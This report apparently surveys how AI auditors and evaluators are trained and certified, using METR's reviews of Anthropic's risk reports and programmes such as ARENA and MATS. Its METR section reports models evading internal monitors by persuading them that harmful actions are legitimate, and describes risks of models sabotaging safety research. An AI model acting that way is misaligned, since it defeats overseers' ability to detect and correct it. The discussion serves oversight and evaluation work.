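# Training and certifying AI auditors and evaluators, and how fast an international inspectorate could be built

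## What AI auditors and evaluators do, and what a profession would add

AI auditors and evaluators test AI systems and examine the companies that build or use them, so that other people can decide how far to trust them. Regulators, hospitals, employers, insurers, investors and the AI companies themselves all have reasons to want this work. Auditors and evaluators come from machine learning, computer security, law, financial audit and other fields. They have no shared course of study, licence or professional body, so an outsider choosing between two auditors has little to go on but reputation.

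That is an inconvenience for a company shopping for an audit, but it would be a much larger problem for an international agency inspecting AI laboratories, because the agency would have to find and train inspectors before it could begin inspections.

### Evaluation, audit, assurance and inspection

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. For example, an evaluator might give a model 200 computer-security exercises on an isolated network, fix the tools and the number of attempts, and count the exercises it solves. The result measures the model's performance, not whether the company should release the model, and may change if the evaluator allows more attempts.

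An auditor examines a system or a company against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. In 2021 Christo Wilson and colleagues audited software from the hiring company Pymetrics against the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Such a conclusion covers only what the auditors could see. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reports that Wilson's team audited only one product because it lacked access to the company's other tools.

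An audit of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, covers more than one product. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define it as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. They grade the confidence an audit can give on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, the auditor relies substantially on what the company says and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at AAL-1 and consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

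Assurance covers audits and other activities that measure and communicate whether an AI system can be trusted. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), an interview study of people in the field, lists several others: impact assessments, done before deployment to identify whom a system might help or harm; red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output; and formal verification, which often uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its requirements. A hospital buying a diagnostic system might ask the supplier for an impact assessment, the supplier's own test results and an outside audit. All three are forms of assurance, but only the last is an audit, although practitioners often use "assurance" and "audit" as synonyms.

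An inspection is backed by legal or treaty authority, and the inspected party cannot simply decline it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) enter a uranium enrichment plant, weigh cylinders and take samples because the country's government has signed an agreement that lets them. An AI company can turn an auditor away or pick a different one, and no treaty gives anyone an inspector's powers over AI companies.

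### First, second and third parties

An AI company's own safety team does first-party assessment when it tests the company's next model. Groves and colleagues call an assessment second-party when an outsider does it under contract to the company, and third-party when the reviewers have no contract with the company, as when a government appoints them. By this strict definition, the accountants who sign a company's accounts are usually a second party, since the company pays them. Groves and colleagues concede that the line is often unclear in practice.

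Most writers use "third party" more loosely, for any assessor independent of the company, regardless of who pays. This definition is more convenient for counting people, but it overlooks an auditor's motive to be lenient when the client can go elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues accept private, paid arrangements but try to limit the resulting conflict of interest. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties, impose cooling-off periods on people who move between AI companies and audit firms in either direction, and urgently seek payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

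### Certification, registration and accreditation

People often confuse these three, but each establishes something different. An auditor who passes an examination in AI auditing holds a certification, which is formal recognition that an individual has shown a defined competence. In professional registration, as the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes it, a regulated industry authority assesses a person's existing skills, knowledge and experience against a professional standard. Teachers, dentists and lawyers work under systems of this kind, and the authority that keeps the register can usually remove people from it.

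Accreditation applies to an auditor's employer. An authorised body, which in Britain is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), confirms that an organisation can test, certify or inspect competently, impartially and consistently. Accrediting firms and certifying individual auditors are both necessary, because an accredited firm may still send a novice, and a firm with certified staff may still bend its findings to please a client.

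The organisation that sets an auditor's examination can itself be accredited, which gives employers some reason to trust the certificate. AI auditing lacks this check, at least in Britain, where the government found that certificates in AI assurance already existed, but that their quality was hard to establish and none came from an organisation with UKAS accreditation.

Proposals for the field do not always use separate terms for schemes that cover people and schemes that cover firms. Brundage and colleagues call for a "Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program" with tiered certifications and specialty endorsements, and the name could refer to a scheme for people, firms or both.

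### What turns an occupation into a profession

A profession needs more than certificates. Established professions, such as medicine and law, have an agreed scope of work, required training that ends in an examination, a code of ethics, a body that represents and disciplines members, and the power to bar people without the qualification from doing the work or using the title. That power probably matters most to the public. Patients don't have to test a surgeon's knowledge before an operation, and a surgeon who does bad work can lose the right to operate. A profession of AI auditors would give regulators who read audit reports the same two assurances.

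*The Professionalization of Everyone?* (Wilensky, 1964) is the usual yardstick for how occupations become professions. It draws on the histories of eighteen occupations to describe a typical order of events. People begin to do the work full time. A training school opens, and training eventually moves into universities. Practitioners form an association, first locally and then nationally. They campaign for legal protection, usually a licence. Finally, they adopt a formal code of ethics.

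American accounting, the profession closest to today's AI auditing, roughly followed this order. According to the Management And Accounting Web, an institute of accountants and bookkeepers formed in New York in 1882, the Wharton School offered a course in accounting in 1883, and a national association followed in 1887, issuing certificates based on experience alone. New York passed the first law licensing public accountants in 1896. *プロフェッション理論の展開* (Hirano, 2010), a Japanese survey of research on the accounting profession, reports that Wilensky treated the code of ethics of 1917, 34 years after the first course, as the point at which the profession was established.

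Even then the training was uneven. The national body's education committee outlined a standard university curriculum only in 1924, and the Journal of Accountancy cites a study which found that 240 of the members who joined between 1917 and 1926 had never finished high school. *The History of Professionalization in U.S. Public Accountancy* uses a stricter test, elite standing in the eyes of the public, and finds that accountancy took about 130 years to meet it. American medicine was no faster. Its first medical school opened in Philadelphia in 1765 and its national association dates from 1847, but states did not begin to experiment with meaningful licensing until the 1870s, according to the University of Oregon's *Tell Me Mohr*, an introduction to the historian James Mohr's work on the subject.

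Professions tend to follow this order, but not always. In Scotland the association came first, for reasons that had little to do with public service. According to Hirano, accountants handled 55% of bankruptcy cases in 1851 and took 78% of the trustees' fees. When a draft reform threatened that business in 1853, they founded a society in Edinburgh to fight it, and they had a royal charter within two years. The founders of such bodies then faced a dilemma that AI auditors would face too. Easy entry lowers the quality of the members, while strict entry drives those excluded to found a rival, as rejected English accountants did in 1885.

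Measured against these elements, AI auditing has barely started:

| Element | AI auditing now |
|---|---|
| Full-time work | Yes |
| Agreed scope | No; people use "audit" for anything from one bias statistic to a review of a whole company |
| Training | Courses exist, but no common curriculum |
| Examination | Several competing certificates of uncertain quality |
| Code of ethics | No common code; the UK plans a voluntary one |
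| Professional body | Voluntary groups, none with authority over the field |
| Power to exclude | None; in general, anyone may sell an AI audit |

The gaps may not close. Wilensky's main conclusion was that very few occupations would ever gain the authority of the established professions. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, a short look back at the article, Wilensky (1980) singled out one reason as its most original idea, which is that the knowledge behind a profession can be neither too general nor too specific. Laymen feel they already have knowledge that is too general and vague, while knowledge that is too narrow and specific is "easily programmed". A mixture of book learning and tacit skill learned through supervised practice persuades the public.

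AI auditing might support a profession because it takes judgement to decide which tests to run, whether a model's good behaviour under test will carry over to real use, and what a company has left out of its account. Anyone can talk about trustworthy AI in general terms, and software can run a fixed set of tests without an auditor, so neither activity is likely to support a profession. The fifteen practitioners and experts whom Groves and colleagues interviewed broadly agreed on the expertise involved, but disagreed about how to apply it and how much of it an auditor needs. Some also warned that certificates might not make practice uniform enough to improve it.

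Nuclear inspection started from a much easier position. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept agreements that oblige them to account for their nuclear material, and the inspectors' basic task is to check those accounts. The IAEA uses a fixed threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb. Its recruits come from the established disciplines of physics, chemistry and nuclear engineering, so the agency mainly has to teach them inspection, not the science. AI inspectors could count chips, but nobody has agreed on a unit for a model's dangerous capabilities, and AI evaluation is not yet an established discipline from which to hire.

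### The present workforce

In a roadmap, the UK government estimated that Britain has 524 AI assurance companies, which employ about 12,500 people, or some 24 each, and put the sector's gross value added at £1.01 billion for 2024. Official counts vary widely, however. The roadmap also cites an official analysis from November 2024 that identified 161 UK-based assurance firms.

Most of the 12,500 do not test frontier models. Assurance also includes governance advice, impact assessments and compliance software, and firms independent of the companies they assess make up a relatively small part of the market. The typical customer is a business that wants to adopt AI and needs to know, for example, whether a hiring tool is biased or a diagnostic system is accurate. A firm that wants to move into frontier work needs access, which the AI companies control. According to Brundage and colleagues, most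 outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, and developers who give more access do so through private contracts whose terms are rarely public.

Headcount is also a poor measure of quality. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. The figure of 12,500 therefore greatly overstates the pool from which inspectors for AI laboratories could be recruited.

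### Who does the auditing in published audits

Research on AI audits often leaves out the auditor. In August 2026 Davis and colleagues published a scoping review, which maps a field without grading each study, of what they call system integration audits. These look beyond the model to how an AI system's parts work with one another, with other systems and with the people around them. The review covered 58 documents, selected from 4,259. Only 44.8% of the 58 used the word "auditor", and most of those didn't indicate the auditor's position, qualifications or skills. At most two of the 58 (fewer than 5%) referred to an established standard or certification.

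Davis and colleagues found at least ten kinds of participant in the audits the documents describe, rather than a single auditor role. Developers of the audited system took part in 46.6% of the documents, and end-users led the audit in 39.7%. Nearly three quarters of the documents took an internal approach. Together they set out more than 28 methods for assessing 33 different qualities. Some were unclear about what was being audited. One was presented as an audit of systems that classify skin cancers but measured only the accuracy of the models inside them.

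The sample is narrow and older than its publication date suggests. The reviewers searched in November 2024. Nearly two thirds of the documents propose or outline an audit instead of applying an existing method, and only 29.3% cover general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems. Commercial auditors may follow firmer rules than those in the academic literature. Still, half the papers leave out the auditor, so the field probably has no settled idea of the auditor's job.

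Aerospace, which Davis and colleagues use for comparison, has had integration audits since the 1960s. These audits are expected to have an independent outside auditor, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence from the whole system when the fault involves the whole system. Third-party auditors under US aviation certification must complete a specified course in quality management. Even so, two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after updated control software went into service without adequate review. The AI audits in the review were chosen because they look at whole systems, but they mostly lacked the outside auditor and the standard. Davis and colleagues conclude that they resemble evaluations more than formal audits.

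## The skills the work requires

A curriculum for AI auditors has to start from what auditors do, but auditors of frontier AI seldom publish enough about an assignment to show this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is a partial exception. In October 2026 it published a review of a safety argument made by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and disclosed the terms of the work.

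### One assignment from start to finish

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, covers three catastrophic risks from its own models: misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. It might sabotage safety research while appearing to help with it. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 15, 2026, and METR had to decide whether outsiders should believe this.

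Evaluators need to understand contracts and conflicts of interest well enough to see which terms of their work could bias a finding, because readers can allow for those terms only if they know about them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that they worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and that Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. They also call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic removed nothing, and after it read the draft, the reviewers made small changes to the wording and method but did not change their conclusions.

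Next the reviewers had to analyze the argument, which Anthropic built from eight numbered claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Several more concern the models' aims. Anthropic argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little expected harm, and that severe misalignment it has missed is either very unlikely or, if it appears only in certain situations, low in expected harm. It then argues that its safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm. The last two claims are that its threat analysis is sufficient and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low.

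Reading such an argument is a different skill from running tests, and closer to the work of a safety engineer or a barrister. The reader has to work out which claims matter most to the conclusion, and whether it would still hold if one of them failed. Akinai (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports for a Japanese news site that METR's reviewers agreed the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. If safety rests mostly on what models cannot yet do, each more capable model weakens that conclusion.

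METR's reviewers also examined a benchmark of covert capabilities that Anthropic had used as a proxy for a model's ability to evade the system that monitors its use inside the company. They judged it a poor proxy because it did not test some ways of evading a monitor, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. To notice this gap, a reviewer needs to know how benchmarks work, how the monitoring works and how an attacker would think, because rerunning the benchmark would only reproduce the score.

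Real incidents then supplied evidence that the benchmark could not. According to Akinai, METR noted that models had since used such methods in practice. At least one incident also fitted a severe, previously unknown kind of misalignment that is present only in certain situations, which Anthropic had argued was unlikely. The reviewers therefore doubted the whole line of argument that such cases are improbable. As in accident investigation, the evaluator has to establish what happened and decide which general claim it counts against, without treating one event as proof that every claim has failed.

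The reviewers had the internal version, so they could also compare it with the public one. The internal version included examples of worrying behaviour by models and of how the monitoring had responded. After reading these examples, METR rated two routes to sabotaging safety research as riskier, and the monitoring as weaker, than the public evidence suggested. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items. To make such a recommendation, evaluators have to weigh the public value of a fact against the help it might give an attacker or a competitor, which takes some knowledge of security as well as AI.

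#### Stating how far to trust the conclusion

The best guess of Jurkovic and colleagues at METR was that the risk was low. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

An example with invented figures shows why both judgements are necessary. Suppose a reader starts out 80% sure that the risk is low, and the company's method returns "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. A "low" result then raises the reader's confidence only to about 84%, because the method would probably have returned "low" either way. If the method returned "low" only 10% of the time when the risk was high, the same result would raise confidence to about 97%. An evaluator who reports the result without saying how often the method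 misses a high risk leaves out the most important figure.

The reviewers' two main recommendations were that Anthropic should attack its own monitoring system from end to end to find gaps, and that it should expand its list of threats to include AI that corrupts the company's internal decisions about safety. The first requires people who can plan a security exercise, and the second requires knowledge of how companies make decisions, which computer science courses rarely teach.

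METR published the review 97 days after the date to which Anthropic's conclusion applied. Brundage and colleagues say an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it automatically when any of those assumptions no longer holds. Auditors would have to learn to write conclusions with an expiry condition, such as the release of a more capable model or a change to the monitoring.

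### What other assignments add

A review of one document needs few interviews and little large-scale testing, but METR's other work for Anthropic has used both. To assess how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. It also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access to the model. In one, an AI agent had to carry out open-ended research and write a report. The evaluators needed the skill to build and run such tests, choose the few worth running in that time, and judge how much of the company's evidence to accept.

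Evaluators also need statistics, including survey design. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research, criticised a survey for its sample size and for the granularity and framing of its questions. A machine-learning engineer without training in survey research might not look for these faults.

Auditors also need skill in questioning people, which they cannot practise by reading alone. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. When METR (2026) later reviewed the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, it asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and judged the company's redactions against four criteria. Interviewers without evidence of their own have little to check answers against, but METR could compare the company's account with its own evidence,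 including its measurements of how long a software task the model can complete.

More access does not always make the judgement easier. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to non-public data, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Evaluators in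 this position have to explain a conclusion in writing to readers who cannot see the reasons for it, which takes practice.

Evaluating biological risk requires different people, because only someone who knows how hard chemical and biological weapons are to make can judge whether a model's help would matter. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February report. Akinai records that it received the unredacted report and 110 pages of further material, and that Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe through known chemical and biological weapons was very small but not negligible, and that the risk from novel weapons was low but considerably uncertain.

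### How the skills change with the level of assurance

The October review relied on a single company document. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how an auditor might come to rely less on the company's word. An auditor needs more access to give more confidence. Depending on the level and the scope, this may include examining the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and interviewing staff. The skills in the last column of the table are inferred from the access and conclusions at each level.

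| Level | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor assumes | Access | Skills that become important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of one system | Much of what the company says is true | Some non-public information, mostly chosen by the company | Testing models; reading technical claims critically |
| AAL-2 | More about risks across the company | Less of what the company says | More non-public information | Interviewing; checking governance and security practice |
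| AAL-3 | Risks across the full range of systems and processes | Little without checking | Deep access across the company | Tracing claims back to original records; combining evidence from many fields |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor in any material way | Nothing material on the company's word alone | Enough to discover concealment | Forensic investigation; verifying hardware and computing use |

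Brundage and colleagues recommend that frontier developers start at AAL-1 and that the most advanced of them aim for AAL-2 soon. METR's October review has features of both levels. It examined risks across a whole company, the broader view expected at AAL-2, but took its evidence from the company's own report, as is typical of AAL-1.

METR's access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review, announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access like that of its employees. According to Akinai, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk team. They can watch how Anthropic trains its models and how its safeguards operate, whereas earlier evaluators mostly saw finished models and reports. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and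 information about the design of its models, though it may share design information when it matters to a risk. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove material in agreed categories and has the final say on what falls within them. METR may tell readers what access it had.

These terms look closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, and they demand more of the people involved. An evaluator who sits among a company's engineers has no prepared file and must decide each day what to examine. Evaluators must also keep one company's secrets from reaching another and avoid adopting their hosts' view of the risks. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. METR also had to compare four companies on the same question for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from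 AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are out of reach for reasons that are clearest at AAL-4, where an auditor must rule out deception. The auditor can check that a training log is genuine, but must also establish that no important log is missing. A company might show accurate records from one data centre and conceal a training run in another. To catch this, auditors would need a reliable way to account for a company's computing power and link it to particular models. They would also need to examine secret material without taking it away. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read it on site under strict confidentiality agreements, or having an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share. Both help keep the material secret, but an auditor who relies on a summary must have reason to trust the system that wrote it.

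Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund research into these methods. They also want the leading companies to take part in early pilots, first at AAL-3 and later at AAL-4. Nobody can write a full syllabus for the methods until they exist. A school could already train people for AAL-1 and much of AAL-2, and it could teach related skills, such as forensic accounting and computer forensics, to those who may later work at the higher levels.

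### What practitioners say an auditor should know

Groves and colleagues interviewed practitioners for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two research and advocacy organisations. The practitioners agreed more on which kinds of knowledge the work requires (technical, legal and risk) than on how much of each.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from people picturing different jobs. Someone who audits a hiring tool for bias has to know discrimination law and enough statistics to compare selection rates, but may never need to read a model's training logs. METR's reviewers needed a detailed understanding of machine learning and monitoring, but little employment law. A syllabus that gave every subject equal time would suit neither kind of auditor.

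In its summary of research by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, the UK government separates governance roles from technical ones and identifies knowledge that both share. A governance specialist might examine who at a company can stop a release, while a technical specialist tests whether the model is dangerous enough to justify stopping it. Each needs to understand the other's findings. An auditor who reads that a model "passed" a safety test should at least know to ask what result would have counted as a failure.

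The division leaves open how deep the shared core should go. METR's criticism of the covert-capabilities benchmark suggests that the core must go fairly deep, because the flaw was in how a technical score related to a company safeguard. A governance specialist with a day's introduction to benchmarks would probably have accepted the score, and a technical specialist who had never studied the safeguard would have had nothing to compare the score with.

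### Britain's attempt to write the skills down

British assurance firms told the government that they struggled to find people with the full range of skills, which probably includes machine learning, law, and AI governance and standards. Courses in some of these subjects exist, but the government found it unclear what combination an assurance professional needs. It therefore decided in September 2025 to convene a consortium, made up of professional bodies and organisations that set and check standards, to develop a framework of skills and competencies.

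The consortium launched in June 2026 under BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, which had earlier called for a register of AI assurance professionals. The government gave it three main tasks for its first year: a voluntary code of ethics, the competency framework, and a map of the information that assurance providers need from their customers. The map is relevant to skills because an auditor who never sees training data does not need to know how to analyse it.

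The government plans to use the framework to design a certification scheme, and to check whether existing courses cover what it requires before deciding whether to pay for more. Nine months passed between the roadmap and the launch, and the first year, which began in June 2026, runs to mid-2027. Courses based on the framework would come after that. A training body that wanted to start sooner would have to write its own list of skills and revise it when the official one appeared.

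The government wants the consortium to consider existing standards and courses in cybersecurity, data science, software development, internal auditing and privacy, so that people already working in those fields can move into AI assurance. It suggests that auditing could be the first specialism to be certified, because it is more mature than the rest of AI assurance. It also describes the UK Cyber Security Council, which assesses people against a common standard of competence and commitment while recognising separate specialisms.

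The framework could be less useful for frontier AI because it is broad and may become outdated. A framework that also covers routine checks of hiring tools and diagnostic systems may offer little to someone who must judge whether a model could evade its monitors. The government declined to certify assurance processes for now partly because best practice is still emerging, and a fixed certificate might suggest agreement where none exists. A list of approved techniques would have the same weakness. METR drew on incidents that came to light after Anthropic had made its argument, so no list written beforehand could have included them. A framework would last longer if it described abilities, such as finding what a test fails to measure, and left current techniques to course materials that teachers can change every few months.

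### One general auditor or a team of specialists

A general auditor suits a small assignment. A company that wants to know whether a hiring tool is biased may not be able to pay for a lawyer, a statistician and an engineer, and one person who knows enough of each subject can do the work. Using a single auditor also avoids the risk that each specialist approves one part and nobody examines the whole. Brundage and colleagues describe a related mistake, the abstraction error, in which an auditor tests one component in isolation and treats the result as if it covered the organisation. For example, a model may be safe enough behind the filters on a company's public product but dangerous inside the company, where staff use it without those filters.

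Auditing frontier AI is too broad a job for one person. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI, and they expect deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one applicant in five is strong in each of these four fields, and that strength in one is unrelated to strength in another. Only one in 625 would be strong in all four, but an employer hiring a specialist for each field could choose from a fifth of the applicants every time. In reality the fields overlap, so the odds are better, but British firms' complaints about hiring also suggest that people with such a broad mix of skills are hard to find.

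In these cases, the work was divided among several people or organisations. METR used three people for a lightweight review of one section of Anthropic's report. For the August report as a whole, METR reviewed misalignment and automated research, while SecureBio reviewed chemical and biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditing organisations without enough expertise should subcontract or form consortia.

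But specialists who cannot follow one another's work would make abstraction errors more likely. A team best fits the evidence if its members share a substantial core of skills, each add one specialism, and answer to a lead auditor responsible for the overall conclusion. The lead needs less depth in any one field but more practice in weighing conflicting evidence, which people mostly learn by working on audits under someone experienced. Modular certificates could record the core and the specialisms separately, and an international inspectorate could define its jobs the same way.

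Secrecy limits how large such a team can be. Anthropic gives employee-like access only to a small team under an enforceable contract, and requires METR to wall that team off from its other staff, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. A member who encounters an unfamiliar hardware security problem cannot simply show the evidence to a colleague outside the team. A team of six must therefore have nearly all the necessary skills itself, so each member may need a second specialism, which would lengthen training.

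## How evaluators are taught today

No established degree covers the mix of skills that METR's reviewers needed. People learn to evaluate frontier AI at a university, in a short course or research fellowship, or from an employer, and some combine two of these.

### University courses

Until recently, universities offered very little training in AI assurance. Cari Miller, an American specialist in AI governance, told an accountants' conference on the subject in May 2025 that "there's no university course for this." She had learned from published standards, other experts and software companies' product demonstrations, according to *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025), an account of the event by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW).

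Nine months later, a university course opened, though it covers only evaluation, which is one part of assurance. The *International Programme on AI Evaluations* first ran from February to May 2026, mostly online, with a final week in Valencia, Spain. Its organisers wanted graduate students and people who might later hold decision-making positions, including technical researchers in AI safety teams. More than 600 people applied for 40 places, according to *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation* (Mason-Williams, 2026), an account by a doctoral student who took the course.

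Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, paid for the programme, so the main demand on students was time: about 20 hours a week, or some 340 hours over four months. *The world’s first academic programme dedicated to AI Evaluation*, a page from ValgrAI, the graduate school that sponsors the course, lists 150 scheduled hours: 90 online, 20 in hands-on courses and 40 in Valencia. Graduates receive a diploma worth 15 European credits, equal to a quarter of a year of master's study.

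The course has ten modules, each with a small practical project. Students start with model architectures, metrics and experimental method, then go on to benchmarks, red teaming, the internal workings of models, and tests of alignment and control. One module, on construct-based evaluation, covers whether a test measures the ability it is named after, a problem familiar from psychological testing. The last two modules cover regulation and AI's effects on society. Small teams then design and carry out an original study, aiming for publishable work.

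This diploma is the closest thing yet to a curriculum for frontier evaluators, because it teaches governance and technical method in one course. The first students finished in May, so it is too early to know what graduates will go on to do. The organisers intend to turn the pilot into a full master's degree.

Other universities teach evaluation as part of another subject. A Northeastern University course on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, covers building test sets and using one language model to grade another's answers. This is useful preparation for testing models, but auditing a company requires very different skills. Accountants have even less relevant training available. ICAEW offers an online course in generative AI, but it teaches accountants to use the technology in their own work, not to audit it.

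### Intensive courses and research fellowships

Most newly trained frontier evaluators probably come through short programmes outside universities. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches machine-learning engineering for AI safety in five weeks at a shared office in London. Applicants must pass a coding test and an interview, and the organisers look for people who program well in Python and are likely to pursue a career in AI safety. The programme houses its participants and receives support from Coefficient Giving.

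ARENA ran a course for 29 people in January and February 2026. A second course, in May and June, drew 571 applicants, and 26 people finished it. Choosing students for the second course took longer than the 33-day course itself. Applications opened on February 24, offers went out on April 15, and teaching began on May 25, 90 days after applications opened.

#### The syllabus, week by week

The first week of the ARENA syllabus is optional and covers the basics of neural networks. Students practise with PyTorch, the standard software for building them, and work through how training adjusts a network. In the second week they build a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and learn methods for studying its internal workings. For example, they might train a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to test whether the model represents a particular fact. The third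 week covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Students write two standard learning algorithms, then apply reinforcement learning to language models, using human ratings as the reward.

The fourth week covers evaluation. Students begin with threat modelling, working out how a model could cause harm and what abilities it would need to do so. They write test questions with the help of a language model, then run tests using Inspect, a software library from the UK's AI Security Institute. They also build agents by giving a model tools and a loop for using them, because many dangerous abilities appear only when a model can act. The week ends with AI control, the study of safeguards meant to hold even if the model tries to get round them. Students spend the fifth week on a project of their own and on job hunting.

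An evaluator trained this way has had five days of training in evaluation and up to fifteen in the engineering behind it. The engineering matters because someone who has built an agent can tell a weak model from a badly built test. But the evaluation week seems to be the least developed. On average, the students thought they could have learned its content on their own in 1.3 weeks, against 3.3 for reinforcement learning, and only one of the 26 chose it as a favourite. Some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including baselines and statistical significance. The students' average confidence in evaluation still rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10, but these are self-ratings and don't show whether the students can design a good test.

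Past students have gone on to engineering jobs at METR, the UK institute and Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates frontier models. The course's short-term effect on careers is less clear. Six of the summer's 26 students had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up when they finished, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were applying for jobs, and two of those applications resulted directly from attending the course.

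#### Learning through research

MATS, the largest AI safety fellowship, works more like an apprenticeship. Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks full time in Berkeley or London on a research project, under a mentor from an AI company, a government institute or a nonprofit. They have no common syllabus, and evaluation is one of many topics, alongside interpretability, governance and cybersecurity. One summer 2026 project was to build realistic benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity. A fellow on such a project would learn a lot about one kind of test but perhaps little about others.

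Anyone aged 18 or over may apply to MATS, even without previous experience in AI safety, but few are admitted. The acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers.

MATS charges its fellows nothing, and in the summer it gave them a stipend of $15,000 and $12,000 worth of computing, according to Dhan, who works for the programme. By the autumn it had raised the computing allowance from about $4,000 a month to $8,000. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the fellowship, puts the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, so 100 more would cost about $4 million, a small sum for a government.

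Mentors are harder to find than funding. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 100 mentors for 120 fellows, and each mentor meets a fellow for at least an hour a week. ARENA's taught course had 26 participants, with a head teaching assistant and three others who took turns. An agency that had to train evaluators quickly would do better to copy ARENA's course and keep apprenticeships like MATS's for people who will lead audits.

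Of the MATS fellows who graduated before 2025, 80% work in AI safety or security, and 10% have helped found a start-up in the field. In a survey of 123 former fellows, 32 credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with a stronger CV and 24 with professional connections. Successful graduates were more likely to answer, so the survey probably overstates the programme's benefits. The answers also suggest that part of a fellowship's value is as a credential, which a recognised certificate could provide more cheaply.

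Smaller fellowships follow the same pattern. At LASR Labs in London, teams of three or four write a paper over 13 weeks. Pivotal, also in London, takes about 25 fellows at a time and pairs each with an outside mentor for nine weeks.

#### Whether these programmes pick the right people

With so many applicants for each place, selection matters almost as much as teaching. MATS (2026), an analysis of the fellowship's own admissions, compared applications with mentors' later ratings. Across three cohorts, the application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings. Scores on a standard coding test predicted admission but had almost no relation to how well fellows then did.

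Coding ability may still matter. Only people who were admitted were rated, and among people who can all program, small differences in programming may not matter much. But the result does suggest that the programmes turn away many people who would have done well, and that a larger intake need not be much weaker. An inspectorate could take more trainees than it needed and choose among them based on their work.

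### Training on the job

British assurance firms mostly train their own AI auditors. Research by the Alan Turing Institute for the UK government found that they do so because outside courses are expensive and few are of practical use to an auditor. The skills appear in Britain's occupational standards, but they are scattered among the standards for other jobs. As a result, newcomers have no clear way in except to find an employer willing to teach them.

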